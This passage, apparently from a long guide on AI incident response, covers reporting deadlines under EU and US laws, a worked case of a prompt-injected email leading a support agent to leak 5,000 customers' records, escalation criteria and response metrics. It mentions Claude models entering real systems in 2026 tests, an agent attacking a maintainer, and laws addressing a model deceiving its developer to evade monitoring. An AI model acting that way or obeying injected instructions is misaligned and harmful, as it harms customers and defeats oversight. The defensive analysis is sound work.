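| **EU AI Act:** providers of high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 2 days |
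| | A death | Same | 10 days |
| | Any other serious incident | Same | 15 days |
| **EU code of practice:** signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Same | 5 days |
| | A death | Same | 10 days |
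| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days |
| **SB 53:** frontier developers | Critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury from such an incident | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| **RAISE Act:** frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office within New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
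| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury from such an incident | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

The deadlines in Article 73 are maximums. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and it must report a death as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause.

#### The European rules

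The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For example, a system may indirectly harm a patient by misreading a scan so that a doctor chooses the wrong treatment. A widespread infringement harms the collective interests of people in several member states. According to the draft guidance, it triggers the two-day deadline only if it is also a serious incident.

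Article 73 can complicate an investigation because a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples. The rule restricts investigations and doesn't mention emergency containment, but hurriedly changing settings can destroy the same evidence. The provider can reduce this conflict by copying the settings and logs before changing anything, and by stating in its first report what it is about to change.

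It's also unclear when Article 73 starts to apply. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and bind their providers and deployers (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts.

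The amendment sets new dates without mentioning Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Read literally, the reporting duty has applied since August 2026, but it doesn't cover any systems without rules that define which ones are high-risk. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the two later dates for incident reporting too, which is the more sensible reading. Even then, many older systems won't be covered, because the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

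The postponement doesn't affect general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. Signatories then send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

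#### California and New York

Both state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest projects reach. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
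- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last event counts even if no one is injured, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits this definition to certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

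SB 53's effective date is 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated an amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still showed that date on 24 October. A developer covered by both laws will have to meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, which is a fifth of the time California allows. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that this separate standard conflicts with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

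New York's reporting duty covers every frontier developer, but the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Security and privacy rules

An incident involving AI can also trigger rules that have nothing to do with AI.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
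| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data | Breach of personal data, unless it's unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after awareness | Missing details in stages |
| NIS2, EU cybersecurity law | Essential and important entities in listed sectors | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | Final report one month after the notification |
| DORA, EU law on financial firms' IT | Financial entities | Major IT incident | 4 hours after rating it major, at most 24 after awareness | Update within 72 hours of the first report, final report a month after the update |
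| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after notification of an incident |
| US securities rule | Companies listed in the US | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it's material | Amendment with missing details |
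| CIRCIA, US critical infrastructure law | Covered organisations in critical sectors | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 after a payment, once the final rule applies | Updates |
| California breach law | Businesses holding residents' data | Theft of listed kinds of personal information | Residents within 30 days of discovery | Attorney general within 15 days of telling residents, if more than 500 are affected |

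Under GDPR, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A report to the authority after 72 hours must explain the delay. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only when the risk is high. This proposal is separate from the AI amendment, and companies shouldn't rely on the longer limit unless it becomes law.

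The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, ahead of most of its other requirements. CIRCIA dates from 2022, but its deadlines do not apply until a final rule from CISA takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

The AI Act removes some of the overlap between these rules. If the provider of an Annex III system already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The draft guidance applies this to NIS2 and DORA. For GDPR, the Commission says only that the duties may overlap and that it will clarify this later.

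### The support-agent theft, hour by hour

Suppose the support company is based in the EU and has customers there and in California. It isn't listed in the US and doesn't train models. The first report on Thursday is a recommended addition to the timeline.

| Time | Event | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Records start to leak | None, because nobody knows |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Alert fires | Earliest start a regulator might argue for |
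| Wednesday 15:00 | Analyst opens the alert | Brief investigation begins |
| Wednesday 16:00 | Query log confirms the theft | GDPR clock starts |
| Wednesday 16:40 | Administrator revokes the tokens | None |
| Thursday 12:00 | Company sends its first report to the data protection authority | GDPR's first reporting duty met after 20 hours |
| Thursday 16:00 | 24 hours since confirmation | Early warning would be due if NIS2 applied |
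| Friday 10:00 | Company informs customers | Meets the duty to tell people at high risk |
| Saturday 09:00 | 72 hours since the alert | GDPR deadline on the strictest reading |
| Saturday 16:00 | 72 hours since confirmation | GDPR deadline |

GDPR sets its reporting deadline in hours, so a deadline that falls on a weekend doesn't move to Monday. If the company waited until Friday afternoon to start its report, it would have to find a lawyer and the right logs on a Saturday.

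Of all the rules above, only GDPR clearly applies.

| Rule | Applies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | An outsider has 5,000 people's details and could use them for fraud |
| California breach law | Probably not | Names, addresses and orders aren't enough; passwords or card numbers with security codes could be |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Customer support for a shop isn't a high-risk use |
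| Code of practice, SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | The company doesn't develop models |
| NIS2 | Probably not | Selling household goods isn't a listed sector, though running an online marketplace is |
| DORA and Cyber Resilience Act | No | The company isn't a financial firm and doesn't make digital products |
| US securities rule and CIRCIA | No | The company isn't listed in the US or part of critical infrastructure |

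The model's supplier might be a frontier developer, but neither state law would require it to report this theft. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the model followed a stranger's instructions without trying to deceive its developer.

The answer under the AI Act could be different if the agent assessed customers' credit and the theft happened in 2028. The leak might then be a serious incident, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But the draft guidance covers only infringements that interfere significantly with such rights on a large scale, and none of its examples is a theft of data. A provider would have to guess whether 5,000 customers count as large scale. Reporting early would be safer, since an incomplete first report has few drawbacks.

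### Events that nobody has to report

If the filter had blocked the attacker's email, the company would have had no duty to tell anyone. It also had no duty to do so after 20 November, while the agent could email strangers but nobody had yet exploited this. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act allow voluntary reports of near misses, but a company has little reason to send one.

The gap is more serious for frontier models. The 2026 tests in which Claude models entered real systems would probably not count as critical safety incidents, since there were no known deaths or injuries and no damage near $1 billion. The laws also describe deception of a developer, but Anthropic's final account blamed recklessness. The public learned of these cases because Anthropic chose to publish them.

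Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found that neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires separate reports of near misses. The code of practice mentions them, but only as part of other duties. Gomez and colleagues also say that developers see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them, while outsiders who could judge the harm don't see the event that led to it.

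Official statistics will have the same gap. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* says that California must begin publishing yearly anonymised reports by 1 January 2027, and New York follows a year later. Both states' reports cover critical safety incidents, so they could show no incidents in a year with many near misses. The public can submit reports in both states but rarely sees what happens in a developer's tests.

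### When an incident needs an international response

None of these laws gives a general test for when an AI incident needs cooperation between countries. In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues proposed one, based on AI laws and on incident rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. It uses eight criteria, narrowed from 27, to decide whether to escalate an incident for an international response, alert other countries, or take no international action.

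An assessor applies the tests in this order:

1. **Was AI a cause?** If not, discard. If the evidence is weak, keep the case open and investigate.
2. **Is the system in scope?** The proposal excludes no field, but individual laws may.
3. **Does an immediate trigger apply?** Escalate at once if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen a dangerous model's weights and containment isn't confirmed, or if a developer can't confirm that it can correct or shut down its system.
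4. **Is there a pattern?** Add up the harm from related incidents. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **Is the harm severe?** Escalate if any one kind of harm reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
6. **Does the harm cross borders?** Escalate if harm is confirmed in two or more jurisdictions. Also escalate if it is spreading across borders and either can't be reversed or can't be contained without action abroad. If it is spreading across borders but neither applies, send an alert.
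7. **Does permanent harm affect other countries?** If so, escalate, even if the incident itself is contained.
8. **Was it a serious near miss?** Send an alert if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise discard.

The third test fixes a weakness in the state laws. SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights only when it results in death or injury, but a developer that loses its weights can't see what the thief does with them. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent more.

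The sixth test, by contrast, escalates too much. The support-agent theft passes the first two tests, triggers nothing at the third, and probably stays below level 4. But some of the 5,000 customers live in the EU and others in California, so there is confirmed harm in two jurisdictions and the result is "escalate". A shop's leaked address list doesn't need an international response from governments. The test's heading is about whether coordination is *required*, and a sensible assessor would say it isn't, but the detailed rule has no minimum severity. Adding one would keep ordinary leaks from online shops out of the system.

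Gomez and colleagues tried the tests on ten real or alleged incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored spying with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted for AI models to learn from |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens for an AI agent platform; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
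| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting |

Gomez and colleagues discarded the military case as out of scope, which is inconsistent with a proposal that excludes no field. They considered the case potentially the most severe of the ten, and they suggest that such cases might be referred elsewhere instead of dropped.

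The severity scale also worked badly for some harms. The deepfakes and the psychological harm reached only level 3, because the scale's upper levels rely on tangible results such as deaths or financial losses. Both cases escalated only because they crossed borders. The deepfakes included images of children, but this did not raise their rating.

The cross-border test also works poorly for continuous harm. A chatbot used worldwide may harm a small share of its users every week, so it would always meet the test, and escalation would no longer signal anything unusual. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate of harm rises above an agreed baseline. Nobody has agreed on a baseline, so each developer in effect sets its own.

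The pattern test needs incident records from several developers, and no organisation collects these at the necessary scale. Even complete records would miss some campaigns, such as the Russian cases, which produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered those cases.

The tests have had only a first trial, on ten cases that the people who wrote the tests chose and judged themselves. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers, and recommend exercises with several parties. They also leave open which institution would receive an escalated case and what powers it would have.

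## Measuring the results and comparing them with cybersecurity practice

The support company reports the theft to the data protection authority on time, but its managers still don't know whether they would notice the next one sooner. To find out, they need a few measures that staff calculate the same way every quarter.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time, by severity | First access to alert | One long case dominates the average; unnoticed attacks don't count |
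| Containment time, by severity | First access to containment, and alert to containment | A different mix of incidents looks like a change in speed |
| Share found internally | Incidents the company found itself, divided by all known incidents | An incident that nobody has found is missing from both numbers |
| Deadlines met | Deadlines met, divided by deadlines that fell due | Staff can meet a deadline by lowering the rating |
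| Logging coverage | Systems with complete, tested logs, divided by all systems in use | Systems missing from the inventory are missing from the total |

### How good figures can hide bad results

Suppose the company detects five incidents in a quarter, four of them after 4, 6, 9 and 11 minutes and the fifth, a theft, after 48 hours. The mean of 9 hours 42 minutes is not close to any of the five times, and the median of 9 minutes does not reflect the slow detection of the theft. A useful report gives the median, the slowest case and the share that met the 10-minute target (three out of five). With so few incidents, managers can also read the full list.

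Averages across severity levels are worse. In this example, every incident at a given level takes the same time to contain.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents (levels 1 and 2) | 2, at 10 min each | 8, at 20 min each |
| Limited incidents (level 3) | 8, at 120 min each | 2, at 150 min each |
| Mean of all ten | 98 min | 46 min |

The mean has halved even though the company has become slower at both levels, has had four times as many serious incidents, and has missed its 15-minute deadline for all of them.

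#### Attacks that nobody noticed

An undetected attack has no detection time, so it isn't counted in the average. Suppose attackers steal data from a company ten times in a year, and the company detects six of the thefts within an hour each. It reports an average of one hour, then searches its old logs and finds the other four, each 90 days after it began. The corrected average is 36 days, which is much worse than the first figure even though the company's monitoring has improved. Mandiant's median of 14 days also covers only intrusions that somebody found.

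Simulated attacks avoid this problem because the company knows how many there were. Suppose it runs ten and detects seven, after 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 30 minutes. Only six of the ten met the 10-minute target, even though the mean detection time for the seven is 9 minutes.

#### Deadlines and ratings

A strict deadline gives analysts a reason to choose a lower rating. Suppose the company contains six of its ten level 2 incidents within 15 minutes and the other four in one to three hours, meeting 60% of its containment deadlines. If the analysts had rated those four as level 3, which allows four hours, the company would have reported 100% without containing any incident faster.

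The remedy is to keep the deadline and check the ratings. Someone whose performance isn't judged by the figures can re-rate a sample of incidents, using only the evidence the analyst had at the time. The company should also publish the actual containment times beside the percentage.

#### Coverage and counts

If 18 of the 20 agents in the inventory have complete logs, log coverage is 90%, but it is only 60% if employees have connected ten more agents that nobody listed or logged. A log counts only if someone has sent a test message through the system and then found it in the log.

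The number of incidents is a poor measure of security by itself. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that the count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system and how often that use causes harm. They recommend starting from a precise question. For the support company, the question could be how many of the emails the agent handles from strangers each year lead to a leak of another customer's data.

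Suppose a company's leaks rise from four to six a year while its emails double from 100,000 to 200,000. The rate falls from 4 to 3 leaks per 100,000 emails. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating", because harm per use falls as use grows. They also allow "unclassifiable", which fits better because the fall could easily be chance. At the old rate, the company would expect eight leaks from 200,000 emails, but it would still have six or fewer in almost one year in three.

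Counting reports instead of harm can mislead even more. In a test case on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations these reports covered rose from 2 to at least 10,014, because a few of the 2025 reports involved many people.

### Production incidents at Microsoft

Few companies have enough incidents of their own to learn which measures matter, so larger collections of incidents are useful. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. It found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

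The general sample contains hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI and an equal number from other cloud services for comparison. The researchers read a smaller set of severe incidents with detailed explanations to study causes and repairs. Microsoft's policy prevented them from publishing exact totals or times, so they report times in undisclosed units.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
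|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |
| Incidents mitigated by improvised fixes | 22.4% | 54.7% |

The study covers failures of every kind, and attacks are only a small part of them. Of the severe AI incidents, 49.8% were slow or failing services, 35.7% were failed deployments, and 14.5% were invalid outputs, including faulty content filters. The causes were infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' incorrect use (14.1%) and operators' mistakes (12.7%). The 38.3% is therefore not the share of attacks that monitors miss. It isn't the share of incidents that outsiders found either, because the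 people who reported incidents included Microsoft's own engineers.

Chen and colleagues attribute the high share partly to the services' immaturity, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. Many monitors were adapted from tools for other cloud services. Monitoring may have improved since February 2024, and other companies may do better or worse than Microsoft. Still, a company that relies on alerts alone is likely to miss incidents that complaints would reveal.

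The study gives no detection times. Its average mitigation time for AI incidents is about 1.7 times the average for other incidents, although another passage gives the ratio as 1.83. Low-severity incidents took longest to mitigate because engineers left them until later, which is another reason to report each severity level separately.

Engineers mitigated incidents faster when a troubleshooting guide existed, though the guides may not have caused the improvement, because teams tend to write guides for problems they already understand. Still, a guide takes little effort to write, and the support company could attach one to each serious alert, listing the tokens to revoke and who can revoke them.

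Engineers often mitigated incidents well before they repaired the underlying cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. They often returned to an earlier version or changed a setting instead, because that was quicker. An incident can therefore have a short time to mitigate even though the weakness behind it has not been repaired.

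### What carries over from cybersecurity

| Practice | In cybersecurity | In AI systems | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identifiers | CVE numbers | Work for flaws in products, but not for a risky combination of permissions | Needs changing |
| Severity standards | CVSS | Several competing methods that disagree | Needs changing |
| Information-sharing bodies | Established centres for many industries | New groups and proposals | Carries over, but members must share different information |
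| Forensic evidence | Logs and copies of memory and disks | Also prompts, retrieved text, model version and settings | Needs changing |
| Repeatable tests | Repeat the attack after the repair | Repeat varied attacks many times and report a rate | Needs changing |
| Patches | Supplier corrects the code | Work for the software around a model; retraining may only make an attack less likely to succeed | Carries over for software, no equivalent for the model |
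| Near-miss reporting | Voluntary, with little reason to report | No widely adopted system | No established equivalent |
| Trained staff | Established careers and certificates | Investigators also need to know how to test models | Needs changing |

Some basic cybersecurity habits apply unchanged to AI. Microsoft lists clear ownership, containing an incident before investigating it, letting staff raise concerns without fear, and telling people what the company knows and what it is doing. Written procedures carry over too. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives US civilian agencies one standard set of procedures for responding to incidents and vulnerabilities. AI has no such common set, and the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing such a set third for cost-effectiveness among all AI security priorities.

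Severity standards are less developed. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations that train or test advanced agents to set their own severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and list such scores among the areas for future work. Until a shared scale exists, readers can't compare different companies' counts of serious incidents.

#### Sharing incidents and near misses

Aviation is a better model for near-miss reporting than cybersecurity, because companies rarely have to disclose cyberattacks that failed. Mengesha and colleagues name aviation among the industries where systematic incident monitoring has improved safety.

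*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA-led group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in August 2026. Members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, notify affected organisations and analyse the causes together. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules. The draft also calls for independent governance, so that no single supplier controls the findings.

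Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because otherwise no one else would learn that an agent had tested a boundary and failed.

The support company could contribute the injected email, the order of the agent's tool calls and the rule that would have caught them, without naming a customer. It is uncertain whether many companies will do this, because SAFE is still a proposal and confidentiality removes only some of their reasons for not sharing incident details.

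The US government is also trying to organise information sharing. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services exchange information on vulnerabilities. In November, a federal task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). At the time, the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was close to expiring.

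#### Training investigators

An experienced security analyst knows how to preserve evidence and trace a stolen token, but may not know that one failed attack proves little about a model, or that an agent's stated reasons can't be taken as fact. Standard career paths that combine these skills are only beginning to develop. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity, started a coalition in October to map careers in AI security.

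Investigators may also have to read harmful content for days, which is distressing in a way that analysing malware usually isn't. Microsoft recommends rotating staff and scheduling breaks, and accepts that this reduces the team's capacity. A shop that runs an AI support agent will rarely need such measures, but a company that runs a public chatbot might.

### One response team or two

The support-agent theft is a good argument for a joint team. The evidence was in the agent's log, the identity system and the database, and stopping the attack meant revoking tokens, which is ordinary security work. With two teams, each could have assumed the other was handling the alert.

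Splitting a team also creates delays, even if nobody makes a mistake. By the earlier queue formula, a team that can close 4 cases an hour and receives 3 takes an average of one hour per case. If the company divides both the staff and the cases equally, each team can close 2 an hour and receives 1.5. The average becomes

1 / (2 − 1.5) = 2 hours.

Specialisation would have to make each team 25% faster, so that it closes 2.5 cases an hour, just to get back to one hour.

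The arguments for a separate AI team are that some incidents have no attacker and that some need expertise a security team may lack. Nearly all the public AI incidents that In-Q-Tel analysed were unintentional. A security team that looks for intruders may close such a case as "not an attack" while the agent is still harming people. Handling discrimination by a hiring model, for example, takes people who understand the data and the law. However, the share of unintentional incidents may be quite different for today's agents, which attackers can reach by email.

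AI developers face the same choice when they hire outside help. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established incident response firms. When a model enters another company's systems, the investigation needs both the research organisations' knowledge of how models behave and the response firms' knowledge of how to investigate a break-in.

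Developers won't solve the problem just by adding staff. METR's president told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. NIST, NSA and CISA caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

The support company should have one team, with at least one member who can test the agent and a list of legal and customer service staff to call. IAPP's *AI incident response plans* similarly recommends an interdisciplinary team and a named person or group responsible for the plan. A frontier developer has enough cases to justify separate specialists in model behaviour, but one person should still lead each incident and have the authority to stop the system.

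### Testing the response in an exercise

Real incidents are too rare to show whether the arrangement works, so Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year with an AI-specific scenario. Most published exercises are tabletops, in which people talk through a fictional crisis.

In June 2024, CISA ran the first US federal AI security exercise with the private sector, a four-hour session with more than 50 experts. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes this exercise and one other. The lessons were used in a playbook for cooperation between governments and companies.

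*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, so the government could no longer limit misuse by pressuring one developer.

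Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. These findings concern government decisions and include no response times that a company could compare with its own. But the support company could lose time in the same way if its analysts had to debate whether one strange email was an incident.

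#### The support-agent exercise

The support company runs its exercise on a test copy of the agent, because a discussion can test who makes a decision but not whether a database rejects a revoked token. The test uses invented customers and an outside mailbox that the company controls. The organiser tells staff that an exercise will take place that month, without saying when.

| Minute | Event | Pass condition |
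|---|---|---|
| 0 | An injected email makes the agent send out one invented record a second | An alert fires by minute 10 |
| Alert | The alert shows only one strange email | An analyst opens it within 5 minutes and starts at level 2 |
| Alert + 5 | The administrator on call doesn't answer | The deputy revokes the tokens within 15 minutes of the alert |
| 30 | The organiser tries a copied token | The database refuses it |
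| 40 | The head of customer service wants the agent back because 80 customers are waiting | The agent stays paused or only drafts replies |
| 50 | The model supplier reports normal operation | The team records this as a claim and keeps investigating |
| 60 | The query log shows thousands of records | By minute 90, a draft report separates known facts from open questions |

If no alert fires by minute 10, the organiser records a failure and raises an alert manually so that the team can still practise the rest of the exercise. The organiser keeps the cause secret until the tokens are revoked, so the team has to pass Microsoft's test before it knows the cause. That test requires one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident.

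Passing that test is only a minimum. If the team declares the incident at minute 15 and stops the agent at minute 75, it passes, even though 4,500 invented customers have lost their data. The team would fail the company's own 15-minute limit, which is counted from the alert.

The scenario should change each time, or staff will learn the answers. One useful variation is Synergetic Solutions' script *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), in which a small company's support agent starts altering other customers' records with a credential that should have expired months earlier. The team has to act before it knows whether a customer tricked the agent, an outsider stole its key or the software failed. Some of the reports the team receives are wrong, as in a real incident, and the exercise is not meant to assign blame.

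After the exercise, the company assigns each failed condition an owner and a deadline, and repeats that part of the exercise after the fix. A few passes are weak evidence. By the same calculation as for clean attack tests, a team that passes four independent exercises in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 53%. The company can test the automatic parts far more often, such as by checking weekly that the alert fires and that the database rejects a revoked token.
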